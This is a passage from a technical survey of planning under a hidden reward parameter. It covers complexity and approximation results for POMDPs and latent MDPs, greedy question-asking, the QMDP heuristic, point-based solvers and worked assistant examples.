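| Any part of the state, with a target to reach | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Any part of the state, with a parity objective | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
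| Which of several MDPs is the true one, with a parity objective | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | Exponential memory, or polynomial with unary probabilities |
| The same, with a fixed number of MDPs | In P | In P | Not in polynomial time unless P = NP |
| The state, except when a signal reveals it, with a parity objective | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | In EXPTIME |

A revelation must be possible at every step. Belly and colleagues also considered weakly revealing POMDPs, in which the agent is certain to learn the state infinitely often, but some transitions never reveal it. Whether the agent can succeed with probability 1 is then undecidable for some parity objectives with only three different numbers.

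The results are also useful for POMDPs without revelations. A planner can add a small chance of revelation to every transition and solve the new problem. If no policy succeeds with probability 1 in the new problem, none does in the original, because the agent can ignore the revelations.

A hidden reward parameter can meet the strong condition. In Belly and colleagues' version of the tiger problem, the tiger stays behind the same door, and its position determines which door is safe, as θ determines the reward. Listening usually gives an unreliable hint, but occasionally gives a sound that is possible only if the tiger is behind a particular door. An assistant's problem is strongly revealing if, after every step and whatever the assistant does, the person has some chance of saying exactly what they want.

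Many assistants don't meet this condition. Answers that are correct 80% of the time never identify θ for certain, however many the assistant hears. Even truthful answers are not enough if the assistant can instead take actions that reveal nothing and leave the task unfinished. In the missing-card game, each draw rules out one card, but no single draw identifies the missing one. The results for latent MDPs still apply in all these cases.

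When θ is fixed, a single revelation is enough, because the agent faces an ordinary MDP from then on. If each step reveals θ with probability 1%, the agent will know it within 459 steps with probability 99%. An assistant that doesn't discount and can wait safely can therefore get almost the full value by doing nothing until the person tells it what they want.

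## How close a fast algorithm can come to the optimum

In many of the hard games so far, the best policy earns only slightly less reward when the formula is false than when it is true. An algorithm could therefore fail to solve such a game exactly and still earn almost as much as the best policy. Whether a fast algorithm can guarantee near-optimal reward when the reward parameter θ is hidden depends on how many values θ can take and how clearly the signals distinguish them.

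### General POMDPs

Lusena and colleagues call a polynomial-time algorithm an ε-approximation if its policy always earns at least 1 − ε times as much as the best policy of the same kind. They assume that no reward is negative. For POMDPs with a finite horizon, they proved that no such algorithm exists for any fixed ε below 1, however close to 1, unless two complexity classes that most researchers consider different are equal:

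| What the policy may depend on | An ε-approximation exists only if |
|---|---|
| The latest observation | P = NP |
| The latest observation and the time, even for a blind agent | P = NP |
| The whole history | P = PSPACE |

In the last row, the algorithm only has to estimate the best expected total, because the policy may be too long to write down. For policies that use only the latest observation, no polynomial-time algorithm can even find one that is at least as good as the average policy, unless P = NP.

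The proof for blind agents starts with the formula game without coin flips, which the agent wins if it makes the hidden clause true. If no assignment satisfies all m clauses, the agent wins with probability at most 1 − 1/m. To widen this gap, Lusena and colleagues chain m² copies of the game together. Each copy picks a new clause, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if it wins every copy. With a satisfying assignment, it still earns 1. Without one, its chance of success is at most

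(1 − 1/m)^(m²) ≤ e⁻ᵐ.

For ten clauses, 100 copies reduce the best chance from 0.9 to about 0.00003, so an algorithm that guaranteed even 1% of the optimum could tell the two cases apart.

This doesn't work directly for formulas with coin flips, because a false formula may lower the agent's expected reward by only an exponentially small amount, and the chain would then need exponentially many copies. Lusena and colleagues instead use a theorem Shamir published in 1992. It turns any problem in PSPACE into formulas that the agent can make true either with probability above 1 − 2⁻ᶜ or only with probability below 2⁻ᶜ, for any constant c ≥ 1.

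In the game, the agent and the coins first set the variables. The agent must then repeat the values as the game checks the clauses one by one. It could cheat by changing a value between clauses, so the game secretly stores the value of one variable chosen at random. An agent caught cheating earns nothing in later copies. With n variables and k copies, the best expected total is more than k(1 − 2⁻ᶜ) in the first case and at most k · 2⁻ᶜ + 2n in the second. For c = 4, n = 100 and k = 10,000, these bounds are 9,375 and 825.

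### One draw instead of many

Both proofs need fresh randomness in every copy, but a hidden reward parameter never changes. If the same clause stayed hidden through all 100 copies of the blind game, an agent that won the first copy could win the rest by repeating its choices, so its chance of winning all 100 would stay at 0.9. In the game with coin flips, an agent that changed one variable without being caught could keep changing the same one.

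Making θ a list of all the clauses in the chain would restore the randomness, but ten clauses and 100 copies would give 10¹⁰⁰ possible lists. Under the standard convention, the input has to list every value of θ. A list of K clauses, with K fixed in advance, has only mᴷ possible values, which is polynomial in m. This is enough to rule out any constant-factor approximation. (The argument below is a derivation, not a published theorem.)

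Let θ be a list of K clauses, each drawn independently from the m clauses of a formula. The game has K rounds, and the agent sets all n variables afresh in each one. In round k, the person nods as soon as a value makes the k-th clause on the list true. If a round ends without a nod, the game is over and the agent earns nothing. In the last round, the value that makes the clause true earns a reward of 1. The visible state records the round, the current variable, the latest value and whether the person has nodded, so the number of states is proportional to n · K. The transitions don't depend on θ.

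The nods don't help the agent within a round, for the same reason as in the hidden-goal game, so it can do no better than fixing one assignment for the whole round. The clauses are drawn independently, so earlier rounds give no information about the current clause. If the best assignment satisfies a fraction f of the clauses, the agent passes each round with probability at most f, and the best expected reward is exactly fᴷ.

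Håstad (2001) proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas with three variables per clause from those in which no assignment satisfies more than slightly over 7/8 of the clauses. Random values satisfy 7/8 of such clauses on average. The best expected reward is 1 for the first kind of formula and at most about (7/8)ᴷ for the second. This bound is about 0.45 for K = 6 rounds and below 0.01 for K = 35.

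Suppose a fast algorithm always found a policy that earns at least half the optimum. In the six-round game, that policy would earn at least 0.5 if the formula is satisfiable and at most about 0.45 otherwise. Because nothing is random after the draw of θ, a computer could tell the two cases apart by playing the policy against each of the m⁶ lists. The algorithm would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. The same argument with more rounds rules out every other constant fraction, unless P = NP.

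The number of values of θ in this proof grows quickly with the number of rounds. With 100 clauses, six rounds require 10¹² values, and 35 rounds require 10⁷⁰. The proof therefore doesn't show that approximation is hard for an assistant with only a few possible goals.

### A grid of beliefs

When θ has only a few possible values, a planner can approximate the belief MDP with a finite grid of beliefs. If every probability on the grid is a multiple of 1/20, for example, the grid has 231 points when θ has three possible values and 10,015,005 when it has ten. The planner runs value iteration over the visible states and grid points. After each observation, it updates its belief with Bayes' rule and rounds the result to the nearest grid point.

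The rounding error is easiest to measure in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For the nearest grid point, this distance is at most

η = |Θ| / (4N).

Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, bound the effect of rounding in two parts, and their method also works for a grid over θ. Suppose that rewards are non-negative and never total more than 1. The expected reward of any fixed plan is then an average, over θ, of numbers between 0 and 1. Changing the belief by η changes this average by at most η. With H steps there are H − 1 roundings, so the planner's estimate of the best total is off by at most (H − 1)η. The reward that its policy actually earns can differ from the estimate by the same amount. The loss is therefore at most

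2(H − 1)η = (H − 1) · |Θ| / (2N).

The planner adds the exact prior to the grid as an extra point. Bayes' rule can magnify a small error in the belief, but the bound still holds because it compares the values of plans and doesn't require the rounded belief to stay close to the true one. Rounding may even give the true θ a probability of zero, and the agent may then see something that is impossible under its rounded belief. If so, the agent can move to any grid point, because the bound already includes the resulting loss.

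A coarse grid may guarantee nothing. With three parameters, 20 steps and a grid spacing of 1/20, the bound is 1.4, although the agent can never lose more than 1. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.05, the planner needs a much finer grid:

| Values of θ | Grid spacing | Grid points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/380 | 381 |
| 3 | 1/570 | 163,306 |
| 10 | 1/1,900 | About 9 × 10²³ |

For any fixed number of parameters, the running time is polynomial in everything else, including 1/ε, where ε is now the largest acceptable loss. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) note in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that planning with two hidden reward functions is therefore straightforward, because a single number describes the belief. With many parameters, a planner has to use the signals instead.

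### Identifying the parameter early

*Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) studies latent MDPs in which every step gives the agent some evidence about the hidden model, whatever action it takes. A latent MDP is δ-strongly separated if, for every state and action, the next-state distributions of any two candidate models are at least δ apart in total variation distance.

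The evidence accumulates quickly. For two distributions p and q, the sum of √(p(o) · q(o)) over all outcomes o measures how much they overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no outcome in common. Under δ-strong separation, it is at most √(1 − δ²), which is less than e^(−δ²/2). Overlaps multiply from step to step, so after w transitions the overlap between two candidates is at most e^(−wδ²/2). If there are L candidates and the agent guesses the most probable one, Chen and colleagues show that it is wrong with probability at most

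L · e^(−wδ²/2).

To bring this below ε, the agent needs a window of 2 · log(L/ε) / δ² transitions, where log is the natural logarithm. Their planning algorithm uses the window as follows:

1. It solves each candidate MDP separately by value iteration.
2. For each history that fills the window, it finds the most probable candidate and the value of following that candidate's optimal policy from then on, counting only the case in which the guess is right.
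3. It works backwards from these values to find the best action for every shorter history.

The agent follows the resulting plan until the window ends, then commits to the most probable candidate. If the total reward is between 0 and 1, a wrong guess reduces it by at most 1, so the policy loses at most ε compared with the best one.

The running time is roughly the number of histories in the window, (|S| · |A|)^(2 log(L/ε)/δ²), times a polynomial. When δ and ε are fixed, the exponent grows only with the logarithm of L. The running time is therefore quasi-polynomial, which is longer than polynomial but far shorter than exponential.

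The number of histories is still enormous. With 100 candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, the window is 74 transitions, which gives about 10²⁵⁵ histories for a problem the size of the office robot's, with 400 states and seven actions. Lowering δ to 0.1 lengthens the window to 1,843 transitions, and the number of histories then has more than 6,000 digits. If the horizon is shorter than the window, the algorithm saves no computation compared with searching through all histories.

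A grid is often better when there are few candidates. With three candidates, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.5 and a horizon of 1,000 steps, the window of 46 transitions gives about 10¹⁵⁹ histories, while the grid needs about 11 billion points per state and step.

The formula can also overstate how much evidence the agent needs. Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee and, after every step, gives a hint that is correct 80% of the time. Then δ = 0.6, and the formula gives 30 hints as the number needed for 99% certainty. With equal priors, the majority of 13 hints is right more than 99% of the time.

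### Why separation doesn't make planning easy

Chen and colleagues proved that, even with strong separation, no algorithm can estimate the best value to within ε in time polynomial in L, |S|, |A|, H, 1/ε and 1/δ unless P = NP.

The proof hides a clause of a formula, as in the blind game, and adds a decoy signal to every step. The signal is one of several symbols, all nearly equally likely. Each clause appears in two candidate models, and the symbols that are slightly more common in one are slightly less common in the other. Any two models are therefore δ apart, but the opposite biases in a clause's two models largely cancel out, so the agent learns little about which clause is hidden.

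With n variables and N clauses, the agent loses at least (1 − 16δ²)^(n/2) / N when the formula is unsatisfiable. The proof sets δ to 1/√n so that the numerator doesn't shrink towards zero as n grows. For 100 variables, δ is 0.1 and the numerator is about 0.00016. These hard instances therefore have weak signals, and an algorithm has to be very accurate to solve them. They don't show that planning is hard when δ stays fixed.

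A stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, covers that case. It is the conjecture that deciding whether a formula with three variables per clause is satisfiable takes time exponential in the number of variables. Chen and colleagues show that, if it is true, the exponent in their running time is close to the best possible. No algorithm that works for all parameters can then run in time |A|ˣ if x grows more slowly than log(1/ε)/δ², or more slowly than log L / (δ² · log log L). The second bound holds even when δ is a small constant, so planning would take more than polynomial time however many signals the agent receives. The same ratio, log(L/ε)/δ², determines roughly how long an episode must be for an agent to learn an unknown model efficiently.

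### When people and rewards provide enough evidence

If the visible state records a person's actions, those actions count as signals, and strong separation requires people with different goals to behave differently in every state. A cook who starts every recipe by chopping onions violates this requirement, as does the coin-flipping person in the formula games.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm also works under a weaker condition, in which only an optimal policy has to separate the candidates. For example, if the cook's actions depend on the recipe only every fifth step, the window must be about five times as long. If a task starts with seven truthful yes-or-no answers that together identify one of 100 goals, the window ends after the seventh answer.

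The weaker condition suits assistants that get evidence without losing reward. In the tea-or-coffee problem, each question reduces the reward by 0.2, and under the best policy the assistant asks at most once and then serves a drink. If the answer is unreliable, the assistant never becomes 99% sure what the person wants, so the separation condition fails even though the problem is easy.

Received rewards can also separate the candidates. Chen and colleagues note that if each reward is 0 or 1, the planner can include it in the next visible state. When only the reward depends on θ, the distance between two parameters is the difference in the probability they assign to a reward of 1. Strong separation requires this difference to be at least δ for every state and action. An assistant that receives nothing until it serves a drink doesn't meet this condition.

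A yes-or-no signal also limits the number of parameters. At most 1/δ + 1 probabilities between 0 and 1 can all be at least δ apart, which is three for δ = 0.5 and 11 for δ = 0.1. For 100 parameters, δ can't exceed 1/99, and the window for ε = 0.01 is about 180,000 signals. Richer signals avoid this problem. If a person has 15 possible actions and each goal makes them choose at random between a different pair of actions, there are 105 goals and any two are at least 0.5 apart.

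### Forgetting the distant past

Golowich and colleagues take a different approach that also works when the hidden state changes. They call a POMDP γ-observable if, for any two beliefs b and b′ about the hidden state, the distributions of the next observation differ by at least γ times the distance between b and b′. For example, if a person names their true goal half the time and a random goal otherwise, and the assistant sees the rest of the state, then the assistant's problem is γ-observable with γ = 1/2.

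Their algorithm bases each action only on a window of the most recent actions and observations. It assumes that all hidden states were equally likely at the start of the window and updates this belief by Bayes' rule. To show that the starting belief hardly matters, Golowich and colleagues prove that two beliefs that receive the same observations tend to become more alike, a property called belief contraction. In expectation, the distance between the true belief and the approximate one after t steps is at most

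(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ · S,

where S is the number of hidden states.

A simpler version of the argument measures the gap between the beliefs by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is at most log S when the approximate belief starts out uniform. Transitions can't increase this divergence. An observation can increase it, but on average reduces it by the divergence between the two beliefs' predictions for that observation, and observability ensures that these predictions differ. This alone gives contraction so slow that the window would have to be longer than the horizon. Golowich and colleagues obtain the exponential rate by also studying how much the divergence varies from one observation to another.

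The window grows with log(SH/ε)/γ⁴, so planning takes quasi-polynomial time for any fixed γ. Under the exponential time hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm exists even for a fixed γ.

Observability is a stricter requirement than separating each pair of parameters. Suppose a person has one of three goals and presses a button after each step with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on the goal. The press probabilities for any two goals differ by at least 1/2. But an assistant that gives the first and third goals probability 1/2 each expects a press with probability 1/2, just as it would if it were sure of the second goal, so the problem is not observable for any γ above 0.

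Because the goal is fixed, the assistant can tell these cases apart by watching twice. A person with the first or third goal does the same thing both times, while a person with the second goal repeats the first action only half the time. When the hidden state can change between signals, the agent may never get a second signal about the same state. Golowich and colleagues show that separating pairs of states is then not enough for fast near-optimal planning. Under the exponential time hypothesis, such planning takes time exponential in some fixed power of the problem's size.

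Observability also requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states. A latent MDP in which the agent sees only s has |S| · |Θ| hidden states but |S| observations, so it is not observable if there is more than one candidate. If an assistant also sees the person's actions, the person must have at least |Θ| possible actions in every state for the problem to be observable.

### Guessing the state from one observation

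Dobson and colleagues replace observability with a weaker condition. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the hidden state from the latest observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. In the example with three goals, the assistant can guess by flipping a coin between the second and third goals after a press, and between the first and second otherwise. This guess is right with probability 1/2 for every goal, so the problem is 1/2-decodable even though it isn't observable.

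If the agent knew when it last guessed correctly, it could forget everything before that guess. It doesn't know this, but it has very probably guessed correctly within a window of recent steps whose length is proportional to log(H/ε)/ρ. Dobson and colleagues' planner therefore stores the actions and observations in the window and a probability distribution, rounded to a grid, over how long ago the last correct guess was. The grid has about one dimension per step of the window, regardless of the number of hidden states, and planning takes quasi-polynomial time for any fixed ρ.

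They prove that every γ-observable POMDP is decodable with ρ at least a constant times γ², so their theorem also covers observable POMDPs. Their condition is also easier to check, because linear programming finds the best ρ in polynomial time, while finding the best γ is NP-hard.

When the reward parameter θ is hidden but the agent sees the state s, the agent can guess θ at random and achieve ρ of at least 1/|Θ|, even without any signals. Dobson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the POMDPs that Burago and colleagues studied, in which only a few states share each observation.

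With many parameters, however, it isn't possible to guess θ well from a single signal. If each state allows k different signals, ρ is at most k/|Θ|, because the probabilities of a correct guess sum to at most k over all values of θ. If there are 100 possible goals and the person can only press a button or not, ρ is at most 0.02. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, rewards of up to 1 per step and an allowed total loss of 1, Dobson and colleagues' formula then gives a window of at least 1,521 steps, which is longer than the task.

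## Approximation methods and what they achieve

Assistants and robots often have seconds or less to choose an action, so their planners use cruder approximations than a fine grid of beliefs or a long window of observations. Some planners ask whichever question rules out the most possibilities, some act as if θ were about to become known, and others rely on sampling or a trained neural network. A few of these methods have a guarantee for every problem of a certain kind. The rest have done well in tests, but possibly only because the test problems were easy.

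### Choosing questions greedily

Suppose the agent's only task is to identify θ, and θ determines the answer to every question. *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (Zhuo and Nagarajan, 2025) defines the optimal decision tree problem as finding the strategy that identifies θ at the lowest expected cost. The problem also arises in medicine, where θ is an illness and the questions are diagnostic tests.

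The usual method is greedy: ask the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly, then repeat. Suppose a person wants tea (probability 0.4), coffee (0.3), cocoa (0.2) or water (0.1), and takes milk in coffee and cocoa only. If the drinks that fit a "yes" have total probability y and those that fit a "no" have total probability n, a question rules out

2yn / (y + n)

on average. This is because a "yes" has probability y / (y + n) and rules out n, while a "no" has probability n / (y + n) and rules out y.

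| Question | Probability of "yes" | Average probability ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Do you want milk in it? | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Do you want tea? | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Do you want coffee? | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Do you want cocoa? | 0.2 | 0.32 |

The greedy method asks about milk first. One more question then identifies the drink, so it always asks two. The best strategy is to ask about tea, then coffee, then cocoa, stopping as soon as the drink is certain. It asks 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 questions on average, so the greedy method asks about 5% more.

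Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identified a property that keeps greedy methods from doing much worse than this. An objective is adaptive submodular if the expected gain from a question never increases as more answers come in. Formally, let Δ(q | A) be the expected gain from question q after the set of answers A. The property requires

Δ(q | A) ≥ Δ(q | A′)

whenever A′ contains all the answers in A and possibly more. In the example, asking about tea rules out 0.48 on average at the start. After the person has declined milk, only tea and water remain, and the same question rules out 2 × 0.4 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.16. After the person has asked for milk, it rules out nothing.

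The probability ruled out is adaptive submodular, meaning that a question's expected gain never rises as more answers come in. That gain is 2yn / (y + n), where y and n are the probabilities of the "yes" and "no" groups. Further answers can only remove candidates from these groups, and the gain falls when either y or n falls. Golovin and Krause proved that if an objective is adaptive submodular and no question is expected to reduce it, a greedy agent with a fixed number of questions achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best strategy achieves. The agent can also skip many calculations, because a question's old gain is an upper limit on its current gain. If one question's updated gain exceeds every other question's old gain, the agent can ask it without updating the others.

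Guarantees are weaker when θ must be identified with certainty. *Cost-Effective Algorithms for Average-Case Interactive Graph Search* (2022) reviews earlier results on this problem. Solving it exactly is NP-hard, and the greedy method's expected cost is within a factor proportional to log(1/p) of the optimum, where p is the probability of the least likely candidate. If one of 100 goals has a probability of one in a billion, log₂(1/p) is about 30, compared with 6.6 for a uniform prior. A version of the greedy method that rounds the probabilities achieves a factor proportional to log m for m candidates under any prior.

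Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor that grows more slowly than log m. This result is for the general problem, where the prior can be any distribution. *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (2019) notes that much less is certain when all candidates are equally likely, a case for which researchers had proved NP-hardness only for factors below 4.

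Both the guarantee and the hardness result concern the worst case, and the constants matter in practice. Zhuo and Nagarajan proved a factor of 8 ln m for a simple algorithm that allows any costs, prior and number of answers, and *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (2026) continues the effort to simplify such methods. For 100 equally likely goals, this factor is about 37. But with yes-or-no questions of equal cost, the slowest strategy that avoids useless questions is to ask about the goals one at a time, which takes about 50 questions on average, and no strategy can average fewer than 6.6. Every strategy that avoids useless questions is therefore within a factor of eight of the best, so a guarantee of 37 adds nothing in this case.

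A more basic limitation is that an assistant rarely needs to identify θ. In the earlier seating example, asking one guest doesn't improve the chance of a correct seating, but asking the other as well raises it from 1/2 to 1. The second question adds more than the first, so the expected reward isn't adaptive submodular, even though the probability ruled out is. Golovin and Krause showed that without adaptive submodularity, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor of |E|^(1−ε) for problems of this kind in general, where |E| is the number of possible questions and ε is any fixed constant above 0, under standard complexity assumptions.

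### Suggesting the most acceptable action

An assistant that only makes suggestions can do well without asking questions. In a helper-action MDP, the assistant earns a reward of 1 for each accepted suggestion. Planning optimally in this setting is PSPACE-complete, but Fern and colleagues proved that a very simple policy loses little reward compared with an optimal one.

The policy keeps a list of the goals that are still consistent with everything the person has done. It suggests the action that is acceptable for the goals with the highest total prior probability. It doesn't weigh how likely the person's past actions were under each goal, and it doesn't plan ahead. Its expected regret (the average number of rejected suggestions) is at most the entropy of the goal distribution,

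H = Σ p(g) · log₂(1/p(g)),

where the sum runs over the goals g.

The proof shows that each rejection at least halves the total prior probability of the goals on the list. Suppose the assistant suggests action a, and the person rejects it and takes action c instead. Every goal that stays on the list must accept c and not accept a. There are two cases:

1. If the goals that accept a made up at least half of the list's probability, removing them leaves at most half.
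2. If they made up less than half, the goals that accept c also made up less than half, because otherwise the assistant would have suggested c.

After n rejections, the goals on the list have a total prior probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal g is always on the list, so p(g) is at most 2⁻ⁿ, and n is at most log₂(1/p(g)). Averaging this limit over the prior gives the prior's entropy.

For eight equally likely goals, the entropy is 3 bits, so the person rejects at most three suggestions on average. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the task, so over 1,000 steps the assistant earns at least 997 on average, compared with 1,000 for an assistant that knows the goal. Over three steps, the bound guarantees only that the assistant earns at least zero on average.

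No policy can do much better in every case. If eight folders are at the ends of a balanced binary tree and each is equally likely to be the target, any assistant is wrong half the time at each of the three levels and averages 1.5 rejections. More generally, Fern and colleagues found problems in which every policy has an expected regret of at least half the entropy. It is an open question whether the true limit is closer to the entropy or to half of it.

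The assistant doesn't need an accurate prior. Using the wrong one raises the bound on the average number of rejections by at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true prior and the assumed one. Suppose one folder has probability 1/2 and the other seven have 1/14 each. The bound under the true prior is its entropy, about 2.4 bits, while an assistant that treats all eight folders as equally likely has a bound of 3. With a uniform prior, the limit of log₂|G| rejections for |G| goals holds in every episode, not just on average.

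This guarantee covers every helper-action MDP, including those that encode QSAT. In those problems, the person can reject only the last suggestion, so every assistant earns at least k − 1 out of k points. The hard part is deciding whether an assistant can always earn the last point, so the PSPACE-completeness result is compatible with the entropy bound. An assistant that can tolerate a few rejections therefore has little reason to plan exactly.

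The proof assumes that the person accepts every useful suggestion and that bad suggestions do no harm. Fern and colleagues have no similar result for general hidden-goal MDPs, where a single wrong action may ruin the task.

### Assuming that the parameter will soon be known

For general hidden-goal MDPs, Fern and colleagues use a heuristic called QMDP. The planner first solves one ordinary MDP for each θ. Let Q(s, a, θ) be the total reward from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally with full knowledge of θ. QMDP scores each action by its average,

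Σ b(θ) · Q(s, a, θ),

and takes the action with the highest score. The work grows only in proportion to |Θ|, and most of it can be done before the assistant starts.

QMDP's score for an action is correct if θ becomes known after that action. Otherwise, the score may be too high, because QMDP lets the assistant choose a different plan for each θ from the second step onwards. QMDP therefore assigns no value to information. If two actions affect the state in the same way and only the one with the lower immediate reward reveals θ, QMDP always scores the other one higher.

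In the tea-or-coffee example, the assistant believes the person wants tea with probability 0.6, and a truthful answer costs 0.2. Suppose it can also wait, which costs 0.05 and reveals nothing. With five steps left, the scores are:

| First action | QMDP score | Best achievable total |
|---|---|---|
| Serve tea | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Serve coffee | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ask | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wait | 0.95 | 0.75 |

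QMDP waits because it assumes that the right drink will be revealed at the next step. Waiting leaves its belief unchanged, so it waits again. After four waits, with one step left, it serves tea, for an expected total of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Asking first would have yielded 0.8. If waiting weren't possible, QMDP would ask, but it would give the question the same score even if the answer were random.

Fern and colleagues expected a small amount of lookahead to be enough to handle questions, but this example shows that the amount can matter. If the planner looks two steps ahead and then applies the QMDP score, waiting twice appears to be worth −0.1 + 0.95 = 0.85, still more than asking.

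QMDP works better when people reveal their goals without being asked. Fern and colleagues tested related heuristics in a game in which a person walks through a 7 × 7 grid to fetch an object. The person must open a door to leave each square, and the assistant can open one door before each move. In a study with 12 students, a heuristic that assumes no further help after the next action cut the number of actions by 55%. Opening doors at random would have cut it by 25%, and knowing the goal would have cut it by 78%.

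In simulations, searching further ahead raised the savings from 54% to 62% but increased the time per decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. The small benefit suggests that the instances were fairly easy. The person's first few steps usually show where they are going, and opening the wrong door does no harm.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes games in which QMDP's assumption is exactly right. The human acts first at each step, and the robot sees her action before it responds. The assumption holds if her first action can reveal her goal to the robot without losing any reward.

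The paper's example is a game with two possible shapes to build. Two blocks are already in place, and the human and the robot add one each. Shape A needs both new blocks on the side, while shape B needs one on the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect one loses 1. Suppose the robot gives A a prior probability of 0.2 and assumes the human acts as if she were alone. A human who wants A always adds her block to the side, and one who wants B chooses the side half the time. After seeing a block on the side, the robot's belief in A is only 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. A human who wants A can't prevent this, even by acting rationally.

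The proposed algorithm adds one round of reasoning. The human expects this robot to make occasional random errors, but fewer after she places a block on top than after she places one on the side. She therefore slightly prefers the top if she wants B. A robot that knows this can infer that a block on the side means A, and the pair builds the right shape for any prior strictly between 0 and 1. Once the MDP for each goal has been solved, checking whether such a code exists takes time proportional to |Θ| · |A_H| · |A_R|.

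The optimality proof assumes perfectly rational players and relies on a preference that can be tiny. If the robot rarely makes errors, a human who wants B has almost no reason to prefer the top, so a real person might choose either. The experiments cover only the two-shape game. The condition also requires a different human action for every goal, so there can't be more goals than actions.

### Backups at sampled beliefs

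Point-based solvers account for the value of information, and they save time by planning for a sample of beliefs instead of all of them. Like exact solvers, they represent plans by alpha-vectors, but they keep only the best new vector at each sampled belief.

Chadès and colleagues worked out a simpler backup for a hidden model that never changes. Let Γ(s′) be the set of vectors for visible state s′. For a sampled belief b in state s, the solver does the following:

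1. For each action a and next state s′, it finds the vector α in Γ(s′) with the highest Σ b(θ) · T(s, a, s′, θ) · α(θ).
2. It combines these vectors into α_a(θ) = R(s, a, θ) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′, θ) · α(θ), where the sum runs over s′ and uses the vector chosen for each s′.
3. It keeps the α_a with the highest average under b.

Each backup adds one vector, whereas an exact backup may add |A| · |Γ|^|Z|. Every vector describes a plan that the agent could follow, so if the solver starts from a valid lower bound, it never overestimates its policy's value.

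Point-based value iteration (PBVI), which Pineau, Gordon and Thrun introduced in 2003, adds beliefs that the agent could actually reach and tries to spread them out. If every reachable belief is within distance d of a sampled one, measured by the sum of absolute differences, the error is at most

(R_max − R_min) · d / (1 − γ)².

With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error of a point-based method is at most 400d, where d is the greatest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest sampled belief. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 therefore requires a sampled belief within 0.00025 of every reachable one, which is rarely practical. SARSOP, which Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee published in 2008, concentrates on beliefs that a good policy is likely to reach. It also maintains upper and lower bounds on the optimal value. If these are close at the starting belief,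 the policy is provably nearly optimal for that problem, even though POMDPs are hard to solve in general.

Hsu, Lee and Rong explained in 2007 why some problems suit these methods. They proved that a planner can find a near-optimal policy in time polynomial in the covering number of the reachable beliefs, which is the smallest number of balls of a given radius needed to cover them. The radius depends on the allowed error.

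The covering number can be small when θ is fixed. Suppose that tea and coffee are equally likely and the assistant receives hints that are correct 80% of the time. Its belief in the favoured drink is 0.5, 0.8, 0.94 or 0.985 when that drink leads by 0, 1, 2 or 3 hints, and continues to approach 1 as the lead grows. Seven intervals of radius 0.01 contain all of the infinitely many possible beliefs, because every belief at a lead of three or more is within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Covering every number between 0 and 1 would take 50 such intervals. However, the covering number can grow exponentially with |Θ| when there are many parameters and each signal rules out a few of them.

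Chadès and colleagues tested several solvers in 2012 on the problem of protecting the Gouldian finch. The first version has two population states and four expert models, and the second has 81 states and two models. "Mixed" solvers treat the population as visible and keep a belief only over the models:

| Solver | 2 states, 4 models | 81 states, 2 models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (incremental pruning) | 5 steps in 349 seconds | 4 steps in 704 seconds |
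| Exact, mixed | 5 steps in 107 seconds | 4 steps in 0.59 seconds |
| Grid of beliefs | Residual 1.28 after 1,831 seconds | Residual 3.84 after 1,849 seconds |
| SARSOP | Residual 0.066 after 1,831 seconds | Residual below 0.001 after 423 seconds |
| SARSOP, mixed | Residual 0.055 after 1,831 seconds | Residual below 0.001 after 19 seconds |

The residual is the change in the value function between two successive iterations, so it indicates how close the solver is to finishing but doesn't measure the policy's error. The timings are old and come from a machine with less than 4 GB of memory, so they are useful mainly for comparison. In the second version, treating the population as visible reduces the belief from 162 numbers to two, which made the exact solver about 1,200 times as fast and SARSOP about 22 times as fast. A further simplification of the exact solver, specific to models that never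 change, gave no noticeable gain on the first version.

The policy didn't always need to identify the right expert to choose well. Experts 1 and 4 both favoured managing fire and grazing. When one of them was right, the simulated manager chose the best measure but had trouble telling which of their models was true.

In *K-N-MOMDPs*, Ferrer-Mestres, Dietterich and colleagues (2021) later simplified policies for the finch and a dengue-control problem to graphs of four to six nodes without a significant loss of quality. These small policies perform well, which is evidence that the instances are relatively easy. The formula games, by contrast, can require a policy to remember exponentially many histories.

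A problem's size does not reliably predict how long it takes to solve. In *Adaptive Management of Migratory Birds Under Sea Level Rise*, Nicol, Buffet and colleagues applied another point-based solver to ten shorebird species. The smallest problem, with 108 states, took 10 seconds. The problems for three species had 78,732 states each and took 3,479, 4,442 and 29,489 seconds. These problems are slightly more general than planning with a fixed θ, because the hidden sea-level model can change from year to year.

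### Tree search with sampled parameters

Point-based solvers prepare a policy in advance. Monte Carlo tree search plans only for the current situation, by simulating possible futures and gradually building a tree from them. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) breaks each simulation into four steps:

1. Selection: follow the tree from its root to a leaf.
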